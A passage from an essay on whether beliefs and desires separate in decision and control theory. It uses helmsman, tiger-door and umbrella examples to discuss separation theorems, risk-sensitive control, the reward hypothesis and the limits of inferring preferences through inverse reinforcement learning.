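The other part is why we describe such preferences with one particular pair of probability and utility functions when other pairs would fit them equally well. The changed credences that fitted Savage's axioms are one example, and the two-door problem gives another. Suppose another player starts with a credence of 0.75 that the tiger is on the left. She counts every reward and cost at two thirds of its value if the tiger is on the left, and at double if it is on the right. Opening the right-hand door at the start is then worth 0.75 × 6.67 − 0.25 × 200 = −45, as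 before, and every other plan also keeps its value.

This player updates by Bayes' rule and chooses by the Bellman equation. She keeps updating and choosing as separate as the original woman does, and she makes the same choices. A separation theorem therefore doesn't single out one pair of beliefs and desires.

The problem itself does single one out, because it states how often the tiger is behind each door. Over many games the tiger will be on the left half the time, as the original 0.5 says and contrary to the second player's 0.75. Beliefs are supposed to match how things are, so anyone who knows the true frequencies can reject 0.75, but an observer who has only the player's choices can't.

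A comment under Dai's post gives two practical reasons for using the usual pair of functions. If only one needs updating when evidence comes in, the agent has half as much work to do. People can also share what they know more easily if they keep it separate from what they want. When the original woman says "85%" after one sound, a friend who is more afraid of tigers can use the figure. The second player would say "94%", which would help only someone who knows how she has scaled her rewards.

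### Agents that do without the division

The theorems show that an optimal agent can consist of an updating part and a choosing part, but not that any agent has to be built this way. The derivation's defenders accept this limit too. An agent could instead follow a large enough table, as the lodger follows his card.

A sufficient statistic is enough for acting well, but less may also be enough. It therefore doesn't follow that a near-optimal agent must carry at least as much information as the belief state in some form, though they sometimes say it does. With the harmless tiger, the best policy is to listen once and open the door away from the sound, which takes no credence and no memory. The woman recovering from pneumonia should carry her umbrella every day, so she can do as well as possible with no opinion about the weather.

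Flint describes how a self-driving car might work if its designers didn't separate perception from planning. It would store its raw sensor data and search through pairs, each combining an explanation of the data with a plan of action. One pair might be "there are two vehicles ahead, so slow down", and another "there is one vehicle, so change lanes". The car would score each pair by how well the explanation fits the data and how well the plan reaches the destination.

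Flint lists three problems with scoring explanations and plans jointly. The car would have to keep all its data since the beginning, repeat demanding perceptual calculations many times, and consider every pairing of an explanation with a plan, which makes a million pairs if there are a thousand of each. A joint score has a further danger that Flint doesn't mention. "The road is empty, so drive fast" scores well on reaching the destination, and this could make up for a poor fit with the data. Keeping the estimate separate from the goal prevents this kind of wishful thinking.

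These demands give a reason to separate estimating from acting that the theorems alone don't, but only for agents that search for plans as they go. Flint's own counterexample is a tree, which grows less where something blocks the light, regrows a lost limb, and moves its roots when the water moves. As far as anyone knows, it does all this without searching for a plan. According to *orthogonality is expensive*, many learning programs resemble the tree in this respect. Model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy or stored values directly from reward, doesn't produce a clean division between a world model and goals. Engineers often prefer it anyway, because it does the heavy computation during training and then needs little to act. However, a policy that is excellent for one reward function may be very poor for another.

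In 2020 Chi Jin and colleagues studied agents that explore before they have any reward function. The agent first explores its environment and records where its actions lead. It then receives a reward function and plans from those records, without exploring further. Jin and colleagues proved that the agent can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it might receive. This looks like a stronger form of separation, since the agent can gather all its facts before it has a goal.

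These proofs make a different separation, however, because the agent can see which state it is in and has to learn how actions lead from one state to another. In the tiger problem, the agent already knows how actions change the state but has to work out where the tiger is. Preparing for every possible reward also requires more exploration. The amount needed grows with the square of the number of states, while an agent that knows its reward in advance can manage with an amount that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

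The same idea gives the woman at the doors a reason to keep her full belief state. Suppose she must stop listening after a few sounds, and only then learns what the prize and the tiger are worth. She may open a door or walk away. If the tiger is harmless, she should open a door whether her lead is one or two. If meeting the tiger is worth −100, opening is worth −6.5 at a lead of one, so she should walk away, and 6.7 at a lead of two, so she should open. If she had kept only "probably on the left", she could not tell these two cases apart and would get one of them wrong.

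If two histories lead to different belief states, then some event is more likely after one than after the other, and there is a bet on that event worth taking in one case but not the other. To choose well, an agent that might be offered any bet after seeing its evidence must distinguish the two histories. It must therefore keep all the information in the belief state, though it may store that information in any form.

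Few agents face such a wide range of possible rewards. If no reward the woman could receive depends on the tiger's colour, an efficient agent in her place would not use memory to store it. Which questions are worth tracking therefore depends on what she might come to want, even though she can update her answer to any one of them without considering what she wants.

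## Cases where estimating and acting cannot be separated

The separation theorems support two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that an agent's best action depends on the past only through its belief state. The strong claim is that the agent can compute an estimate without knowing the loss function and then act as if the estimate were true. Both claims held for the helmsman. For the woman at the two doors, the last part of the strong claim failed because she couldn't safely treat her best guess as certain.

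In other problems, what an agent wants affects the estimate itself.

### Actions that change what the agent learns

An action has a dual effect if it changes both the state and what the agent will learn about the state. The control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced the idea around 1960. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) used it to distinguish between agents that learn only from what they happen to observe and agents that also act in order to learn.

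Suppose a helmsman doesn't know which way his wheel turns the boat. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a problem of this kind:

new drift = 0.7 × old drift + gain × action + 3.5 + noise

The controller measures the drift exactly, but the gain, which is the effect of each unit of action, is uncertain. The best estimate of the gain is 0, with a variance of 0.5, so turning the wheel is as likely to push the drift one way as the other. The controller acts twice and is penalized for the drift that remains after each action and, slightly, for effort.

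A controller that treats its best estimate as true calculates that steering has no effect, so it leaves the wheel alone. The new drift then gives no information about the gain, and the controller's estimate of it is no better when it acts again. Its average cost is 24.10. The best first action that Bar-Shalom and Tse found was 1.67, with an average cost of 17.60. This first turn of the wheel may well push the boat the wrong way, but its effect gives the controller information about the gain to use in the second turn. Three more sophisticated methods that they tested also left the wheel alone.

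Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less, because when an action's effect is uncertain, a larger action makes the result less predictable. In another case, the best estimate of the gain was −0.5, with the same variance. A controller that treated this estimate as exact chose a first action of 5.30 and had an average loss of 17.18. The best first action was 2.46, which reduced the loss to 12.50.

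The weak claim still holds in both cases. If we count the gain as part of the hidden state, the belief state covers the drift and the gain together. The controller can then update this belief state without knowing the costs, and use it to choose an action. It goes wrong only if it acts on a single best estimate.

Acting on the best estimate as if it were certain can still be optimal when actions have a dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse had claimed in 1974 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds exactly when actions have no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in half of the proof and gave a counterexample. As an illustration, suppose a helmsman has no reading at first and then gets an instrument that shows only which side of his course the boat is on. The instrument tells him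 most when both sides are equally likely, so his first correction affects how much he will learn. But his best estimate of the drift is 0, which is a reason to leave the wheel alone. Doing so also keeps the two sides equally likely, so he loses nothing by acting on his estimate.

### Avoiding very large costs

A helmsman near rocks may care more about avoiding a very large drift than about keeping the average cost low. Risk-sensitive control captures this by minimising the expected exponential of the cost, which gives large costs extra weight. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, showed that the best control rule then depends on how large the random disturbances are, unlike in the ordinary problem. Certainty equivalence therefore fails in the risk-sensitive case.

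The helmsman with an estimate of 1, a variance of 0.5 and a cost of (drift + correction)² + correction² chose a correction of −0.5 when he minimised the expected cost. Now suppose he minimises the logarithm of the expected exponential of half the cost. For a correction u, this equals

(1 + u)² + u²/2 + a constant

If he knew that the drift was 1, half the cost would be (1 + u)²/2 + u²/2, where u is his correction, and he would follow the ordinary rule of steering back by half the drift, so u would be −0.5. His uncertainty doubles the weight on being off course, which makes the best correction −0.667. This is the correction he would make if he knew that the drift was 1.33.

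The statistician Peter Whittle found a way to explain this number. *iRiSC* (2021) describes his method, which combines the cost of a possibility with a measure of its improbability and optimises the result. In the helmsman's case, we can imagine an opponent who picks the drift to maximise half the helmsman's cost minus (drift − 1)², where the subtracted term is a penalty for picking an unlikely drift. If the helmsman's correction is −0.667, the opponent's best choice is a drift of 1.33, and −0.667 is also the helmsman's best correction for that drift.

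This imaginary drift depends on what the helmsman wants. If the penalty on effort triples, his best correction is −0.4 and he steers as if the drift were 1.6. In the ordinary problem, changing the penalty left the estimate he acted on at 1.

He can also give only limited weight to large costs. If he used the exponential of the whole cost instead of half of it, its expected value would be infinite whatever he did. *State-Output Risk-Constrained Quadratic Control of Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2022) mentions a related failure that engineers call "neurotic breakdown", in which too much sensitivity to risk makes a controller unstable.

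In this single decision, the weak claim still holds. The helmsman can compute the estimate of 1 and the variance of 0.5 without knowing the costs, and he needs nothing else from the past. On a longer voyage he also needs to know the costs already incurred, because the exponential of a sum is a product, so the exponential of past costs multiplies the exponential of future costs. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the boat has stayed on course or has been far off it, and being far off would already have tripled the exponential. Someone minimising the expected total cost could ignore past costs, because they add the same amount to every option. The risk-sensitive helmsman has to give the possibility that the boat has been far off course three times as much weight, so he steers as if his credence in it were 3/4 rather than 1/2. Another helmsman with the same belief state but a different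 record of costs should steer differently.

Bensoussan and van Schuppen solved this problem for linear systems in continuous time in *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems with an Exponential-of-Integral Performance Index* (1983). The best controller keeps a running summary of its observations, using an equation structured like the Kalman filter but including the penalty for being off course. The summary is not, in general, the probability distribution of the state given the observations, but it becomes the ordinary Kalman filter as the sensitivity to risk approaches zero. In *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (1995), Baras and James extended risk-sensitive control to problems with finitely many hidden states, where the noise need not be Gaussian.

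Whether this counts as separation depends on the definition. Whittle (2016, first published in 1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, says that modified versions of certainty equivalence and the separation theorem still hold. James (2003), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems*, also finds a separation structure, because one part of the controller updates a summary and another chooses the action. He describes the summary as knowledge tempered by purpose. But James (2012), in *Information States in Control Theory*, says that estimation is not separated from control in controllers with this structure, because the cost appears in the filter. Dividing a controller into two parts therefore doesn't show that one holds its beliefs and the other its desires.

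A defender of the division can enlarge the hidden state to include the cost so far. The helmsman then has ordinary joint credences about the drift and the accumulated cost, he updates them by Bayes' rule, and his best action depends only on these credences. This restores the weak claim, but his desires now determine what some of his beliefs are about.

The economists Hansen and Sargent (2004) show in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that distrust of one's own model can produce the same kind of behaviour. Their decision maker wants a rule that works tolerably well even if the model is somewhat wrong. He can first work out what to do for any given future, as in the ordinary problem, and then forecast the future with deliberately distorted probabilities. The distortion depends on his goals because it comes from a game against an imaginary opponent who wants him to do badly.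 He behaves like someone who believes the distorted forecast, so an observer could mistake his caution for pessimism.

Other kinds of caution weaken the strong claim less. In *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021), the agent minimises its average cost while keeping a measure of risk below a limit. Its control rule depends on the noise, but engineers can still design the best estimator separately from the controller.

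### Two controllers who don't share information

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that has a linear system, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but whose best policy is not linear. Two controllers steer the same boat, one after the other. The first sees the drift exactly, but its steering adds to the total cost. The second can steer without adding to the cost, but it has only a noisy reading and doesn't know what the first saw or did. Both aim to minimize the total cost, which is the first controller's effort plus the square of the final drift.

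Suppose the initial drift has a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty for the first controller's effort is 0.04 times the square of the correction. If both controllers follow linear rules, the average penalty is at least about 0.96. Witsenhausen found a better policy. The first controller moves the boat to exactly 5 on the side it has drifted to, and the second can almost always tell from the reading which side that is and steer back by 5. This policy reduces the average penalty to about 0.40.

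The first controller's action has become a signal, so the second controller cannot estimate the drift without knowing the first one's policy. A reading of 3 means that the drift is probably about 2.9 if the first controller leaves the boat alone, but almost certainly 5 if the first controller uses the code. The best policy for the first controller, in turn, depends on the costs.

The woman at the doors avoids this problem because she knows what she has heard and done. Both claims fail for Witsenhausen's second controller, because it can't compute a belief state until the first controller's policy is fixed. A single agent that forgets can be in a similar position. The absent-minded driver in a well-known puzzle, for example, can't tell whether he has already passed an exit.

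In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues showed that a form of the weak claim holds for many problems of this kind. They imagined a coordinator who knows only the information that all the controllers share and gives each controller a rule for using its private information. The coordinator's best choice of rules depends on the past only through a belief state. But this belief state belongs to the imaginary coordinator, and neither person steering the boat needs to have it.

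### Keeping to a plan without exact probabilities

So far every agent has started with exact probabilities. Some decision theorists allow an agent to have a set of priors (starting probabilities) and to judge each option by the prior that makes it look worst. If such an agent also wants to keep to its plans, the way it updates its beliefs may have to depend on its preferences.

An urn devised by the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A woman will draw a ball and learn only whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she can bet on red or black and win a prize if she is right. In one version of the game, a yellow ball wins her nothing, and in the other, it wins her the same prize.

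| Her plan if the ball isn't yellow | Lowest chance of the prize if yellow wins nothing | Lowest chance of the prize if yellow wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 2/3 |

She should therefore plan to bet on red if yellow wins nothing and on black if yellow wins. She then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every prior in her set. Red then has a chance of at least 1/3, while black might have no chance, so she bets on red in both versions. This goes against her plan in the version where yellow would have won.

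After the news, she has the same evidence and faces the same bets in both versions. To keep to her plans, she must still bet on red in one version and black in the other. Her updated beliefs must therefore depend on a prize for a colour she knows she hasn't drawn. If her belief state contains only the updated priors, the weak claim fails.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) developed update rules under which an agent sticks to its plan. The agent updates only some of its priors, selected according to its preferences, the options it had and the plan it chose. In the version where yellow wins, for example, the woman could keep only the priors with at least 30 black balls. Black then has a chance of at least 1/2, while red's could be as low as 1/3, so she bets on black as planned.

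Vanessa Kosoy has developed a version for agents that learn over time. For each prior, the agent also records what it would have gained if events had gone differently. The priors that make black balls rare also make yellow balls common. When yellow is a winning colour, the woman's record of what she would have gained from a yellow ball makes up for black's poor chances under those priors, so she bets on black. This record serves the same purpose as the risk-sensitive helmsman's record of past costs.

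The argument works only if one accepts both the set of priors and the importance of keeping to plans. An agent with a single prior can update by Bayes' rule and will still want to do what it planned. The woman could also write down her plan and follow it without updating her beliefs, but then no current beliefs would guide her choice.

### Choosing what to remember

The separation theorems ignore limits on computation and memory. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, criticises maximising expected utility because it requires a prohibitive amount of computation, and derives a version for agents with limited resources. Such an agent's desires affect which questions are worth tracking, as in the tiger problem, and how it should summarise the answers.

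Suppose the woman with the umbrella hears the chance of rain in the evening but can remember only the word "high" or "low" until morning. If a soaking is worth 0 to her, she should carry the umbrella when the chance is above 0.2, so she should remember "high" for any chance above that. For the woman recovering from pneumonia, the threshold is about 0.067. If both hear a forecast of 0.15, the first woman should remember "low" and the second "high".

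Either woman could still choose well from her full belief state, but neither can keep it. Each can keep only a summary, and the right summary depends on her utilities, so she can't design it without knowing them. If the first woman falls ill overnight, she can no longer tell from "low" what to do.

This dependence is much milder than wishful thinking. Each woman's desires determine where she draws the line, but the forecast alone determines which side the day falls on. Her memory can still be mistaken, as a belief can, and wanting a dry day gives her no reason to remember "low".

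### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

Wanting a dry day might be a reason to expect one if the expectation were pleasant in itself. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) built an economic model on this idea. Their agents enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, and they hold whichever beliefs give them the highest average well-being, counting both the anticipation and what happens. Optimism makes the anticipation more pleasant but leads to worse decisions.

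Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3 and the woman's well-being is the utility she expects plus the utility she gets. If her belief is accurate, she carries the umbrella, expects 8 and gets 8, for a total of 16. If she is sure that it will stay dry, she leaves the umbrella, expects 10 and gets 7 on average, for a total of 17. In this model she should be sure that it will stay dry. The woman recovering from pneumonia would also expect 10 but get only 1 on average, for a total of 11, so she does better with an accurate belief. The two women should therefore believe different things on the same evidence, because they have different amounts to lose.

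Brunnermeier and Parker argue that a little optimism typically leaves people better off, because a small error hardly affects the quality of a decision. If the helmsman's evidence points to a drift of 1 but he persuades himself that it is 0.9, the loss he expects falls by 0.095, while the loss he should expect given his evidence rises by only 0.005.

Both claims fail in this model because the agent's beliefs depend on its utilities as well as its evidence. The separation theorems don't apply, since they assume rewards depend on states and actions, not on how pleasant a belief is. The model may help explain why the students in the lawsuit experiment expected awards that favored their side, although that experiment didn't test whether they enjoyed the expectation.

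The model still requires an accurate estimate somewhere. Whatever sets the woman's beliefs has to weigh the pleasure of expecting a dry day against the true chance of getting soaked, and she can't do this knowingly without losing her optimism. Brunnermeier and Parker don't claim that people choose their beliefs consciously. But if an unconscious process sets those beliefs well, it must respond to the true odds, even though the woman doesn't when she leaves her umbrella at home.

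## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

The separation theorems take a reward function as given, so they don't explain why an agent's goals should take the form of a reward.

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), this assumption is still central to reinforcement learning theory.

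*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. It is trivially true if a goal is defined as a total to be maximised, so a real test needs a different definition of a goal.

### From preferences to rewards

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a preference ranking of histories, and of lotteries between histories, and ask when a reward function can reproduce the ranking. They define this ranking without reference to the environment. For example, a woman can prefer a week of dry walks to a week of wet ones without knowing the local climate.

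Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which give every history a utility. These four are enough to define rewards that add up to the utility of the whole history. Each step earns the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating such a reward can require remembering the entire past, and researchers in reinforcement learning normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience.

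The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. Bowling and colleagues state it as a condition on lotteries. In terms of utility, it means that for any step t and any two histories A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

In other words, putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by γ(t). This discount lies between 0 and 1, and it can depend on the step but not on what follows. To get a reward from this, let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step on its own. Then

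u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

If we apply the same rule to each step of A, the utility of the whole history becomes a discounted sum of rewards. With the umbrella utilities and a discount of 0.9, carrying the umbrella today and having a dry walk without it tomorrow is worth 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking fits such a sum if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

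A sensible preference can easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the woman can tolerate one soaking but would fall ill after two in a row, so a second soaking is worth −20 to her instead of 0. The chance of rain today is 0.1. If she stayed dry yesterday, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 9, and carrying it is worth 8. If she got soaked yesterday, leaving it is worth only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she should carry it. Yesterday's soaking has reversed her preference between the same two plans. The axiom doesn't allow this, because a discount can shrink the difference in value between two plans to zero but can't reverse it.

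Her preference isn't irrational. The axiom fails because a description of today alone leaves out something she has good reason to care about.

### Two rooms and two colours

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found goals that no Markov reward can express. In one version of their problem, the task is a set of policies that a designer considers acceptable. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible total and all other policies earn less.

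Their simplest example of failure has two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that paints a hall and then a kitchen, each either blue or white. The designer doesn't mind which room is which colour, as long as they differ. Let the rewards be these:

| | Paint it blue | Paint it white |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | a | b |
| Kitchen | c | d |

The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c. The unwanted policies, all blue and all white, earn a + c and b + d. Each pair of totals adds up to a + b + c + d.

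Suppose both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, M. Together they earn 2M, so the two unwanted policies must also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal, and the robot has no reason to avoid a blue hall with a blue kitchen. Discounting the kitchen's rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same number. Abel and colleagues report that no reward works in this example, whatever the discount and however the actions move the agent between the two states.

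Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at a time. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will work may therefore be unable to express her goal as a reward, even if she knows exactly what she wants.

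Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by policies because this leaves an agent with very little to work out. The umbrella card by the door would count as a goal, and the lodger would achieve it just by following the card. Their own definition avoids this, but the painting task is a problem for it too. A preference for rooms of different colours violates the fifth axiom, since the better colour for the kitchen depends on the colour of the hall.

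### Enlarging the state

The standard reply is that the designer has left something out of the state. If the robot's state in the kitchen includes the colour of the hall, she can give it 1 point for choosing the other colour and 0 for choosing the same one. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 and both unwanted policies earn 0. The woman's fear of a second soaking can also be written as a reward if the state records whether she got soaked yesterday.

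These additions are small, but others are large. A robot that must paint ten rooms in ten different colours has to keep track of which colours it has used, and there are 1,024 possible sets of used colours. In the worst case the state must contain the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues doubt that agents can reasonably be expected to learn from rewards that depend on the whole history.

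The reply also makes the reward hypothesis less interesting. If the state can include anything about the past, the fifth axiom no longer excludes any goal, and the hypothesis follows from the four older axioms. It then amounts to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with the utility of a history divided among its steps.

A larger state can't help with goals that violate the older axioms. A common example is a goal with a limit on an average. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as it can while keeping its average emissions at 5 units a day or less:

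| Plan | Average deliveries | Average emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 7 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between B and C | 9 | 5 |

The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. This violates independence, because mixing each plan with C reverses the preference. Recording more about each day wouldn't help, because the limit applies to an average over everything that might happen, not to any one history.

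Bowling and colleagues also discuss agents that dislike variance, and say that enlarging the state solves the problem. In their example, it does make the right policy optimal. But suppose an agent scores each option by its average minus three times its variance. The agent prefers 1 point for certain to 0 for certain, but prefers 0 for certain to a coin toss between them, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. These preferences also violate independence, so no reward can reproduce the agent's whole ranking, however much the state includes.

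Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. For instance, a person who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared has no complete ranking for a reward to reproduce. Abel et al. would keep rewards as one language for describing goals, but want researchers to consider others, including logical formulas and limits like the delivery firm's.

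For goals that satisfy the axioms, the proof does derive rewards from preferences. But like Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, it starts with an agent that already ranks some things above others, so its premises include part of what a desire is.

### Why a reward is not a desire

A reward can fit a goal perfectly without being a desire. A desire is a state of the agent, but a reward can be a signal that someone else sends while training the agent. The designer wants the rooms to be different colours and rewards the robot for painting them that way. The robot may learn to paint the hall blue and the kitchen white, and keep doing so after the rewards stop, without representing the rewards or the fact that the colours differ. The reward explains how the robot acquired its policy, but it doesn't follow that the robot wants anything.

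A designer may also reward things she doesn't care about. She might give the robot a point for picking up a brush, just to help it learn. Someone who took the rewards as a list of her desires would wrongly count picking up a brush as one of them.

Animals seem different because nobody sends them rewards from outside. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists distinguish a reward, such as food, from the reward signal that neurons produce in response to it. All of an animal's reward signals come from inside it. But an internal signal isn't the same as a desire. When Adams and Dickinson's rats came to dislike a food, this change in what they wanted made them press less for it, even though no press had ever brought a bad signal.

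This is a problem for the derivation of beliefs and desires from the separation theorems, which uses the reward to represent desire. People's tastes often change, but the reward function in a control problem stays fixed. A defender could include the woman's tastes in the state, so that the reward for a wet walk is low while she dislikes rain and high if she comes to enjoy it. But this fixed function would then describe more than what she wants now, because it also assigns values to walks she would enjoy with tastes she doesn't have, and she may not care about those at all.

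### Rewards that evolution might select

Natural selection could explain where an animal's rewards come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start with a fitness function, which gives each possible life a score that represents reproductive success. For a given kind of agent and range of environments, the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it. The agent tries to maximise its reward without needing to know its fitness.

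They tested the idea in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one life to the next. An agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

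| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row had the most influence. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

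The separate reward for avoiding thirst helps because the agent has to learn by trial and error within a limited life. An agent that could work out the best plan from the start would drink in order to eat, so rewarding it for fitness alone would be enough. The apparent desire for water therefore comes from the learner's limits. The reward also reflects the fact that water is useful wherever the agent is born, though the agent still has to learn where the water is. Facts that hold in every environment can therefore shape the reward, which makes it harder to separate what an agent wants from what it has inherited as knowledge.

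This explains why a reward for water would be useful, but it takes fitness as given. The programmers of the simulation chose what counted as fitness and searched for the rewards that maximized it, so they still supplied a goal. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which nobody scores or selects the reward functions. Agents inherit their parents' reward functions with random changes, learn from them, have offspring, and die of hunger or old age. Reward functions that help agents survive and reproduce can then spread. Fitness here only describes which agents leave descendants, and doesn't specify how things should be. This kind of explanation can therefore derive the content of a reward without starting from somebody's goal.

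It still doesn't explain why an agent should have rewards, because every agent in both simulations learns from rewards from the beginning. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, hold that evolution is necessary but not sufficient for an account of agency. Natural selection also produced trees like Flint's, which, as far as anyone knows, have no reward signal. To derive desires from fitness, one would have to show why selection sometimes favours an animal that represents its goal over one that simply grows or moves in the right direction.

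## What behaviour alone reveals about beliefs and rewards

The separation theorems derive a policy from an agent's uncertainty and rewards. An observer trying to learn what another agent believes and wants has to do the reverse and infer both from its behaviour. This can fail even if the observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do after every possible history.

### Two helmsmen who steer alike

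For the helmsman who steers once against a drift he can't see, the best correction is

correction = −reading ÷ ((1 + noise variance) × (1 + effort weight))

After a reading of 2, he steers by −0.25 if the noise variance is 3 and the effort weight is 1, or if the noise variance is 1 and the effort weight is 3. An observer who knows his correction for every reading can work out only that the two brackets multiply to 8. A perfect instrument, with a noise variance of 0, and an effort weight of 7 would produce the same corrections.

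Showing him the true drift would let the observer work out his effort weight. He would no longer rely on his instrument, so he would steer by −drift ÷ (1 + effort weight). For a drift of 2, that is −1 if his effort weight is 1 and −0.5 if it is 3. The observer could then use the effort weight to get the noise variance from the product of 8.

Watching him for longer helps less than one might expect. Suppose two helmsmen steer indefinitely, each minimising his average cost, and a new disturbance with a variance of 1 pushes each boat between corrections. One has a better instrument and the other has a lighter wheel:

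| | Noise variance | Effort weight | Weight he gives a new reading | Share of the estimated drift he corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better instrument | 1.11 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lighter wheel | 2 | 1.11 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Once their estimates have settled into a routine, both men follow the same rule:

new correction = 0.2 × last correction − 0.3 × new reading

The 0.3 is the product of the two numbers, 0.6 × 0.5, and the 0.2 is the product of 1 minus each number, 0.4 × 0.5. Swapping the two numbers changes neither product, so the men will always steer identically. An observer can discover that the numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, but not which belongs to the estimate and which to the steering.

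All this assumes that the helmsman steers as well as he can. Suppose a tired helmsman makes only half the correction he should. If his effort weight is 1 and he can see the true drift, he steers back by a quarter of the drift, just as a rested helmsman with an effort weight of 3 would. So showing him the drift and watching how he steers no longer reveals what he wants.

### When the agent may be irrational

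Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent chooses the best actions, or departs from them only through random mistakes. Even then, behaviour does not determine the rewards uniquely. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since multiplying all the rewards by 2 does not change which actions are best. Observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can remove the more serious ambiguities.

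People, however, make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming how rational she is. Their observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, and describes her with a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner captures how she gets from what she wants to what she does, including her biases and false beliefs. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward function into her policy.

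Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the policy whatever the rewards are.

Take a woman who does what the umbrella card by the door prescribes. Here are four pairs that fit, besides the sensible one:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is 0 | She follows the card whatever the rewards are |
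| To do what the card prescribes, which earns 1 point | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to do what the card prescribes, which loses 1 point | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The exact opposite of what she really wants | She pursues the opposite of her aims, as skilfully as a sensible person pursues hers |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate because they repeat the policy in another form. The fourth is more worrying, because a helper who believed it would try to get her soaked. If a helper can't rule out any reward function, then for every policy he might follow, there is some reward function on which he falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

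### Why simplicity does not help

The obvious reply is that these pairs are contrived, and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
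2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, which are therefore among the simplest.
3. Reversing both parts of the sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one.
4. A sensible pair also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are, so it is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

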